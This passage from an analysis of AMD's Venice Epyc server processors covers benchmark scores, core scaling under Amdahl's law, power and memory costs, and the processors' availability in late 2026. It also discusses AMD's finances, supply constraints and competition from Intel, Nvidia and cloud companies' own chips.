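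A gain of 93 percent in the most favourable program fits these estimates well. They also suggest that operators who use their Turin servers mostly to compress backups or compile code have more reason to upgrade than those who mainly run Python scripts. With ordinary DDR5, each 9996 core would have less memory bandwidth than a 9755 core, so the gain in compression would probably be smaller.

### One program on hundreds of cores

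One 9655 scores 390 on SPECrate, and two score 782 (SPEC, 2026), almost exactly double. ServeTheHome noticed that in many configurations two processors score slightly more than twice as much as one. A web server or a machine full of agent sandboxes should scale almost as well if its jobs share little data.

Dell's official results come from SPECspeed, a benchmark in the same suite. It runs one copy of each program, which can use many threads if it is written to do so. The scores are for integer programs, and higher is better. Dell allowed only one of the two threads that each core supports, presumably because the second did not help.

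| Server | Cores | Threads allowed | SPECspeed 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 9966 | 192 | 192 | 9.85 |
| Two 9966s | 384 | 384 | 10.5 |
| One 9996 | 256 | 256 | 6.63 |
| Two 9996s, two separate results | 512 | 512 | 6.28 and 6.41 |

According to SPEC, adding a second 9966 raised the score by only 7 percent, and adding a second 9996 lowered it by 3 to 5 percent. A company that needs one program of this kind to finish sooner would waste its money on a second processor.

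The gap between the two models is much stranger, with the 192-core 9966 scoring 49 percent higher than the 256-core 9996 in single-processor tests and at least 64 percent higher in pairs. Too many threads can't be the cause, because two 9966s with a total of 384 threads scored far higher than one 9996 with 256.

Clock speed is a more likely explanation. The 9996 has a base clock of 2.55 GHz, and AMD's July list gives the 9966 a boost clock of 4.0 GHz, which is 57 percent higher. Some of the measured gaps are below 57 percent and others are above it. The 9996s therefore appear to have stayed near their base clock while the 9966s ran at full boost.

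UBPS, the Venice power control that stops lightly loaded cores from speeding up, would have this effect. Dell also submitted energy measurements for the pairs of 9996s but not for the 9966s, which would be consistent with setting up the 9996 servers to save power. This explanation is inferred from the scores, and early firmware could have had a similar effect. Either way, the results are weak evidence that the 9966 is inherently faster, since AMD gives the 9996 a slightly higher boost clock.

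### Why extra cores stop helping

A program that runs on many cores usually has some steps that only one core can do. When a team compiles a large application, for example, hundreds of cores can work on separate files, but combining the results into one program at the end keeps only a few cores busy. If a fraction *s* of the work has to run on one core, the most that *N* cores can speed up the program is:

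speedup = 1 ÷ (*s* + (1 − *s*) ÷ *N*)

Under this formula, known as Amdahl's law, even a small share of serial work greatly reduces the benefit of adding cores to a server the size of Venice. The table compares the 384 cores of two 9965s with the 512 cores of two 9996s, assuming that all the cores are equally fast.

| Share of work on one core | Speedup with 384 cores | Speedup with 512 cores | Gain from the extra cores |
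|---|---|---|---|
| None | 384 | 512 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 278 | 339 | 22% |
| 1% | 80 | 84 | 5% |

In heise online's testing, the open-source 3D program Blender took 100 seconds to render a scene on two 9755s and 88 seconds on two 9965s. The 9965s rendered the scene only 14 percent faster, although they did 25 percent more arithmetic per second in the other test.

If the arithmetic sped up by 25 percent and nothing else changed, about 61 of the original 100 seconds were arithmetic and 39 were other work. If two 9996s did the arithmetic 1.7 times as fast as two 9965s, it would take 29 seconds instead of 49, and the whole scene would take 68 seconds instead of 88. A 70 percent increase in computing power would make this render only 29 percent faster. The split between arithmetic and other work is rough, because some of the 39 seconds may have been spent waiting for memory, which Venice would also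 shorten. A longer render would probably gain more, because preparing the scene would take up less of the total.

Databases and large Java programs have a further problem because their threads often need to change the same data. If a thread on one processor has just updated the stock level of a popular product, a thread on the other processor has to wait for the new value to cross between the sockets. These waits become more frequent as threads are added. Running several smaller databases, each confined to part of one processor, avoids most of these waits but only works if the data divides neatly. An online shop could split its customer records by country more easily than its stock records.

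The rest of the server can also hold the processors back. When ServeTheHome tested Turin servers with 768 threads, faster drives and network cards made an appreciable difference, especially with the 9965. A server with 1,024 threads puts even more load on them. If a reviewer tested Venice with drives from an older machine, the drives might therefore have limited the results of some database tests, and a buyer who reuses old drives could see the same limit.

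Software for ordinary servers may not be designed for so many threads either. Windows divides processors into groups of at most 64 threads, so a server with two 9996s has at least 16 groups, and an older program may use only one of them. AMD's white paper has a chapter on operating-system schedulers, which decide where each thread runs. Buyers with such programs may find it simplest to divide the server into virtual machines.

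### Measured energy and power supply

Dell's energy results come from the servers with two 9996s. A higher SPEC energy score means the server used less energy for the same work.

| Result for two 9996s | Speed score | Energy score |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.28 | 1.50 |
| Second | 6.41 | 1.36 |

The second server was 2 percent faster but used about 10 percent more energy, so its average power was about 13 percent higher. A difference in clock speed could explain this, since the last few percent of speed require the most extra energy. A different number of memory modules or faster fans could also explain it. An operator running long jobs overnight would do better with the first configuration.

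These measurements are a poor guide to a fully loaded 9996, because SPECspeed leaves many cores idle much of the time. An operator planning a rack of busy servers should still allow for the full 600 watts per processor.

That much power can be a problem outside a data centre. ServeTheHome warned that Turin's 500-watt models would force owners of 120-volt power supplies to reconsider. A common American 15-ampere circuit provides 1,800 watts at that voltage, but a continuous load should use no more than 80 percent of that, or 1,440 watts. If a server needs 200 watts per processor for memory, fans and other parts, a pair of 9965s stays just under the limit at 1,400 watts, while a pair of 9996s exceeds it at 1,600. To run the 9996s, a small company or test laboratory would need a larger circuit, a higher voltage or a lower power limit on the chips.

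### How settings change a comparison

A processor's score can vary a lot with how testers set up the server. The notes to SPEC's result for the 9965 describe a heavily tuned one. The testers used AMD's own compiler, divided each processor into four memory regions, turned off memory encryption and let each chip run as fast as its 500-watt limit allowed. A cloud company that rents encrypted virtual machines couldn't turn off memory encryption.

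Comparing an untuned Venice server with that Turin result would understate the gain between generations. Testing both generations under the same conditions avoids this, but the conditions still favour one chip or the other. For example, only Venice can use MRDIMMs, so testing both with ordinary memory would reduce Venice's maximum bandwidth by more than a third without affecting Turin's.

According to the same notes, the testers compiled the Turin programs on a server with two 256-core Venice chips and 2 TB of memory. This had no obvious effect on Turin's score, since the programs were built for Zen 5. They ran the test on 29 January 2026, so Venice servers were already reliable enough for everyday work more than nine months before AMD made the chip generally available.

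Settings matter most in the comparison with Vera. ServeTheHome calculated that Nvidia's GCC figure for the 9755 differed by about 16 percent from the official result. An Epyc lead of that size over Nvidia's published score for Vera might therefore come entirely from the compiler and settings.

The 9686F's lead over Vera is probably too large for that. AMD's 96-core chips were already 31 percent ahead in July when tested with the same compiler as Nvidia's, and the result from Tom's Hardware suggests the same conclusion.

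### Checking AMD's forecast of 70 percent

In June 2025 AMD forecast that Venice would deliver 70 percent more performance than Turin. Tom's Hardware measured a 93 percent gain, so some programs can exceed that forecast. The best result in AMD's July tests was a 73 percent gain in AI data processing, although AMD used one processor in each machine and Tom's Hardware used two.

The largest gain in any one test can't confirm a forecast of overall performance. If the best of a reviewer's ten tests showed a 93 percent gain, the other nine would have to average 68 percent for the geometric mean to reach 70 percent. If those nine averaged 50 percent, as AMD's July tests did, the overall gain would be 54 percent.

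The forecast fits some kinds of work much better than others. Compression could gain 86 percent by the estimate above, because Turin's cores were short of cache and memory bandwidth. Python would gain about 50 percent, and web serving gained only 18 percent in AMD's own July test. A buyer who compresses or compiles all day could reasonably plan for a 70 percent gain if the server has MRDIMMs. For a mix of business software, 50 percent is a safer assumption, and a single program that can't use all the cores may gain much less.

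## Shipping, cloud access, supply and rivals, as of December 2026

AMD opened general sales of Venice on 10 November 2026, the day Tom's Hardware published its tests. The announcement covered only the SP7 models. Gibson reported that all the leading server makers were shipping Venice systems and that cloud instances from Microsoft and Oracle were "coming soon".

### What customers can buy

GIGABYTE's *Giga Computing Accelerates Enterprise AI at Scale with 6th Gen AMD EPYC™* promised SP7 servers from the first day. One runs a 256-core chip at full power in a case one rack unit high, using closed-loop liquid cooling that circulates coolant inside the server. Customers can therefore run an Epyc 9996 in a server this thin without water pipes in the server room, although the air conditioning still has to remove the heat.

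AMD listed the 9996 at $14,904 on 5 November, according to EconoTimes, the same price as in July.

AMD also announced an embedded version on 10 November. Embedded processors go into equipment such as firewalls, storage systems and chip testers, whose makers often sell one design for years. EconoTimes' *AMD Brings 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC Chips to Embedded Infrastructure* (2026) reports that AMD promises seven years of support. *AMD extends Epyc across AI infrastructure* (Peddie, 2026) lists six models with 64 to 256 cores. The 128-core model was due on 15 November, and AMD expected to start shipping the others by the end of the year. The 64-core 9556 has full-size Zen 6 cores, which makes it more likely that the server chip of the same name does too.

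### Earlier deliveries for Helios

AMD's largest customers had Venice chips before November. Chief executive Lisa Su told analysts on 3 November that AMD had begun "revenue shipments" of Venice in the third quarter (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*). That quarter ended on 26 September, more than six weeks before general availability.

In the same quarter, AMD started shipping its MI455X GPU in volume. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle switched on their first Helios racks, which combine these GPUs with Venice host processors. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) describes Meta as still validating Venice in its labs in July. *AMD earnings* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta's Helios racks were running by late October.

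AMD hasn't said how many of the early Venice chips went into Helios. Some may have gone to cloud companies, which were installing Venice servers in the fourth quarter. Either way, the early deliveries didn't help companies that wanted to order a few ordinary servers.

Helion, not to be confused with Helios, is AMD's reference design for racks built around Venice. In its all-CPU form, it holds up to 144 Venice processors, with nearly 74,000 threads in total. Su said that every major server maker planned to offer Helion and that the first systems would ship in the fourth quarter.

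A full Helion rack with 256-core chips has 36,864 cores. In July, AMD advertised "over 40,000 agents" for a rack, which would require some cores to run more than one agent. At 600 watts each, the processors alone use 86 kilowatts. If memory, fans and other parts add 200 watts per processor, the rack needs about 115 kilowatts. An operator with 100 kilowatts available would have to limit each processor to about 490 watts.

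### Renting Venice in the cloud

Most companies that want to try Venice without buying a server have to wait. Microsoft's Azure HDv2 virtual machines are in preview, which lets customers test a service before it opens fully. Oracle's Compute E7 instances are not yet available. EconoTimes reports that neither company has given a date for general availability. The best guide is Su's forecast that the cloud instances will arrive in early 2027.

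Microsoft (2026) announced HDv2 in July for preparing data, searching, training and coordinating agents. Microsoft promised nearly 500 cores, 4 terabytes of memory and 32 terabytes of local storage, but by November it listed more than 500 cores and 3.8 terabytes of memory. Two 9996s have 512 cores in total, so the largest HDv2 machine probably uses nearly all of a two-processor server, with a few cores reserved for Microsoft's own software.

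Microsoft lists the memory as DDR5-8800. That is faster than the 8,000 million transfers per second that Venice supports with ordinary modules, so Microsoft is presumably using MRDIMMs below their top speed. At 8,800, sixteen channels carry:

16 × 8,800 million × 8 bytes = 1,126 GB/s

Each of the 256 cores gets 4.4 GB/s of memory bandwidth, compared with 6.4 GB/s at full MRDIMM speed and 4.8 GB/s in the 128-core Turin. A customer who rents HDv2 to compress or compile large amounts of data may therefore gain less than the earlier estimates for full-speed MRDIMMs suggest.

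HDv2 has about 7.6 GB of memory per core. If a coding agent's sandbox reserves 4 GB, the machine can hold roughly 950 sandboxes, or nearly two per core. Rafael Dietrich, who plans CPU and storage capacity at OpenAI, similarly said that more cores let researchers split dataset preparation into parallel jobs, as long as there is enough memory for each one.

Microsoft also plans HXv2, for chip design and simulation. It will have stacked cache and 176 cores running at more than 5 GHz. Two 96-core processors would provide 192 cores, leaving 16 for other uses. HXv2 needs the 9006X, which AMD doesn't plan to ship until the second half of 2027.

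### The schedule for 2027

In July, Amir (2026) pointed out in *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip* that AMD wouldn't ship the full line until 2027, and that is still the plan. Reports at the July launch differed on when the SP8 models would arrive, but GIGABYTE's later date of March 2027 for its SP8 servers fits AMD's target of the first half of the year.

| Product | Status or expected date |
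|---|---|
| SP7 processors and servers | On sale since 10 November 2026 |
| Embedded SP7 processors | First model due 15 November, the rest by the end of 2026 |
| Azure HDv2 | In preview; AMD expects cloud instances in early 2027 |
| Oracle Compute E7 | Announced without a date |
| SP8 processors | First half of 2027; GIGABYTE's servers in March |
| 9006X, with stacked cache | Second half of 2027 |
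| Verano, with low-power memory | Second half of 2027 |

In July, Mujtaba (2026) reported in *AMD EPYC Verano "Highest Frequency" & Venice-X "3D V-Cache" CPUs Launch* that AMD had confirmed 2027 launches for both the 9006X and Verano. Su showed a Verano processor on stage in San Jose on 12 October, so AMD has at least built the package. That is weak evidence of an early launch.

The wait for SP8 matters most to smaller buyers, because until it arrives even the smallest Venice systems use the larger SP7 socket and its sixteen memory channels. A company that needs 32 cores this winter will probably do better with Turin.

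### AMD's results and market share

AMD's third-quarter revenue rose 45 percent from a year earlier to $13.4 billion, and net income rose 95 percent to $2.43 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD expects to outsell Intel in Q4 for the first time*. Second-quarter revenue was $11.5 billion (AMD, 2026). Third-quarter revenue from the data centre business, which sells both Epyc processors and AI GPUs, grew 97 percent to $8.5 billion. That increase of about $4.2 billion was slightly larger than the whole company's, because gaming sales fell 40 percent.

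AMD doesn't publish a separate revenue figure for server processors, but Su's comments allow an estimate. She expects the AI business to overtake the processor business for the first time in the fourth quarter, according to EconoTimes' *AMD expects revenue growth above 80% in 2027 on AI chip demand* (2026). Processors were therefore still the larger business in the third quarter, and probably brought in more than $4 billion.

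Very little of that can have come from Venice. Su credited the growth mainly to Turin, which cloud companies now offer in more than 540 instance types. Sales to cloud companies and to other businesses both more than doubled. The results are good evidence of demand for server processors, but not of how well Venice is selling. Su called early demand for Venice the strongest for any new Epyc generation. Server makers have committed to more than 240 Venice systems, 20 percent more than for Turin, which implies about 200 for Turin.

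AMD forecasts fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion, plus or minus 3 percent, and Intel forecasts $15 billion to $16 billion. Even the low end of AMD's range, $16.5 billion, would put it ahead of Intel for the first time. Both totals include PC chips, and AMD's includes many GPUs, so they don't show which company sells more server processors.

AMD (2025) put its share of server processor revenue at about 40 percent in November 2025. Mercury Research, a firm that tracks processor sales, put it at 46 percent for the first quarter of 2026. AMD told analysts that it gained revenue share again in the third quarter, but gave no number. If AMD's chips cost more on average than its rivals', its share of revenue overstates its share of processors sold.

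AMD expects its server processor revenue to double in 2027. In July it forecast that the market for data centre CPUs would grow from about $26 billion in 2025 to $220 billion in 2030, an average of 53 percent a year. If the market grew by 53 percent in 2027 while AMD's sales doubled, a 46 percent share would rise to about 60 percent. That seems unlikely in a single year, so AMD is probably counting on the market to grow by more than 53 percent in 2027.

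### Shortages of processors, wafers and memory

AMD had expected server revenue to grow by more than 70 percent in 2027. Three months later, it raised that forecast because customers had expanded their plans and it had secured more supply, according to the translated transcript in 东方财富网's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026), a report on a Chinese finance site. The report summarises AMD's position as demand exceeding supply, which is limited by wafers, package substrates, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging.

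Su was less direct in Kovar's account. When an analyst asked whether demand would outstrip supply if AMD could get more components, she replied that AMD was working with its suppliers to increase output, but didn't say how many orders it couldn't fill.

Some of these limits apply mainly to GPUs. Venice doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside a GPU in the same package. A shortage of that memory could delay Helios racks and leave more Venice chips for ordinary servers, at least for a while. Limits on wafers and substrates affect both GPUs and Venice.

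The evidence of a shortage of N2 wafers is indirect. TSMC was still raising its 2-nanometre output in the middle of 2026, and smartphone makers want the same wafers. At the earlier estimate of 160 square millimetres per Zen 6c die, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 390 dies. If flaws ruin 8 percent of them, about 360 remain, enough for 45 of the 256-core processors, which use eight dies each. AMD would then need about 22,000 wafers to make a million of these processors.

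Each wafer supplies 45 processors, so its price matters much less to AMD than its availability. If TSMC charged $10,000 more per wafer, each 9996 would cost AMD about $220 more to make, or 1.5 percent of its list price. AMD therefore has good reason to pay for extra capacity when it can find it.

AMD had built up $11.5 billion of inventory by the end of the third quarter, mainly to prepare for data centre sales, 东方财富网 reports. Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, fell by almost two thirds, according to Dina. These figures are consistent with AMD buying parts well ahead of a large increase in shipments, though they cover GPUs as well as Venice.

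Any shortage will probably affect smaller customers first. AMD plans deliveries jointly with its largest customers, including which data centres the GPUs will go to. A company ordering twenty servers has no such arrangement, so it should ask for a delivery date before it commits to moving its software.

### What it costs to fill sixteen memory channels

Memory is a more immediate problem for many buyers, because it can cost more than the processor. Su blamed higher memory and component prices for slowing PC sales late in the third quarter, and servers use the same kind of memory chips.

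Each SP7 processor needs sixteen memory modules to reach its full bandwidth. The table shows what they would cost at assumed prices of $5, $10 and $15 per gigabyte. Server memory cost roughly $5 per gigabyte before the shortage. The last column gives the price per gigabyte at which the modules would cost as much as a 9996.

| Sixteen modules of | Total | At $5 per GB | At $10 per GB | At $15 per GB | Equals the 9996's price at |
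|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB | 1,024 GB | $5,120 | $10,240 | $15,360 | $14.55 per GB |
| 128 GB | 2,048 GB | $10,240 | $20,480 | $30,720 | $7.28 per GB |
| 256 GB | 4,096 GB | $20,480 | $40,960 | $61,440 | $3.64 per GB |

With 256 GB modules, the memory would have cost more than the processor even before the shortage. Large modules often cost more per gigabyte than small ones, and MRDIMMs need extra buffer chips, so actual totals could be higher than those in the table.

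Venice still does more work per dollar than Turin when memory prices are high. A Turin 9965 with twelve 64 GB modules has 4 GB per core, the same as a Venice 9996 with sixteen. At $15 per gigabyte, the processor and memory together cost $23,508 for Turin and $30,264 for Venice. That is 29 percent more for Venice, compared with 24 percent more for the processor alone. In AMD's July tests, the 9996 did about 50 percent more work on average than the 9965.

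That comparison applies to a company that has to buy a new server either way. A company that already owns Turin servers would have to weigh the full cost of Venice against keeping servers whose memory it has already paid for, and it may prefer to wait for memory prices to fall.

### Intel, Nvidia and the cloud companies' own chips

| Processor | Cores | Threads | How customers get it |
|---|---|---|---|
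| AMD Epyc 9996 | 256 | 512 | In servers from many makers |
| Intel Xeon 6+, "Clearwater Forest" | 288 | 288 | In servers from many makers |
| Intel "Diamond Rapids" | – | – | Due in 2027 |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 | 176 | In Nvidia-based systems and from some cloud companies |
| Amazon Graviton5 | 192 | 192 | By renting from Amazon |

Intel's Clearwater Forest has more cores than any Venice chip, but they are small, efficient cores that run one thread each. Each is likely to do less work than a Zen 6c core running two threads. AMD claims a lead of 2.2 times over Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P, but that comparison doesn't help a customer choose between Venice and Clearwater Forest for thousands of light, unrelated jobs.

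Intel makes Clearwater Forest's core dies in its own factories, so it doesn't need TSMC's 2-nanometre wafers for them. If AMD can't deliver, Intel could win orders with a slower chip that arrives sooner.

Diamond Rapids, Intel's next server processor with full-size cores, should arrive in 2027, when Venice will be up to a year old. AMD usually releases one main generation every two years, which would put Venice's successor in late 2028, so Venice and Diamond Rapids may compete for a year or more.

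Nvidia's Vera competes with Epyc mainly as the host processor beside a GPU. A customer that buys complete racks from Nvidia gets Vera with them and has little reason to add an Epyc. But Peddie reports that AMD says more than ten large cloud companies and AI laboratories use Epyc hosts, some with Nvidia GPUs. That count covers all Epyc generations.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all design Arm server processors for their own clouds. These chips can be worthwhile even if they are no faster than Venice, because the companies avoid paying AMD's profit. AMD's data centre business earned $2.9 billion in operating income on $8.5 billion of sales, or 34 cents per dollar. A cloud company that can make an adequate chip keeps part of that money, minus the cost of designing it.

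### Will AMD's lead last?

AMD's best argument for Venice is how much work one processor can do. EconoTimes says the 93 percent gain over Turin that Tom's Hardware measured came from the SPEC CPU 2026 integer throughput test. That test combines fourteen programs, so the result is much better evidence of a broad improvement than the same gain in a single program would be. It is also close to the gain of nearly 90 percent that AMD's July score implied with the same compiler. Tom's Hardware didn't submit the result to SPEC, so it remains an estimate.

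In November AMD also claimed that Venice delivers up to 3.7 times the performance of Nvidia's Vera on the older SPECrate 2017 benchmark. AMD estimated Vera's score itself, so this claim adds little to its July comparison, which used Nvidia's published score and put Venice at 2.24 times Vera's performance.

Software is the other main reason to expect the lead to last. AMD stresses that server makers, operating systems and security tools have supported Epyc through six generations. OpenAI chose Epyc as the host for its first custom AI chips, and Google did the same for its TPU 8tx accelerators, although it has its own Arm processors. Both companies could have avoided x86 if they had seen a clear benefit. They chose Turin, though, so their decisions are evidence for Epyc in general but offer little evidence about Venice.

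Cloud companies are the greatest long-term threat to AMD. They are among its largest customers, and they can steer their own customers towards cheaper Arm instances. A web shop owner may never notice the change, but a bank with old x86 software would. AMD's position is therefore probably safer among businesses that run their own software than in new cloud services, where agents have created much of the recent demand.

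Agents could also work against AMD if models become so fast that each tool call holds up the user. Operators may then start to pay more for speed per core. The 256-core Venice is slower per core than Vera, so AMD would have to rely on its 96-core model and on Verano, which won't ship until the second half of 2027.

Some of the demand also comes from companies that AMD helps to finance. AMD agreed to invest $1 billion in Meta, Dina reports, and pledged in July to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes. Both companies run Helios racks, which contain Venice chips as well as GPUs. Most of their spending with AMD is probably on GPUs, but if AI companies cut back, AMD would lose processor sales too. Orders from the banks, retailers and hospitals that bought Epyc servers for the first time in the third quarter would be better evidence of lasting demand for the processor.
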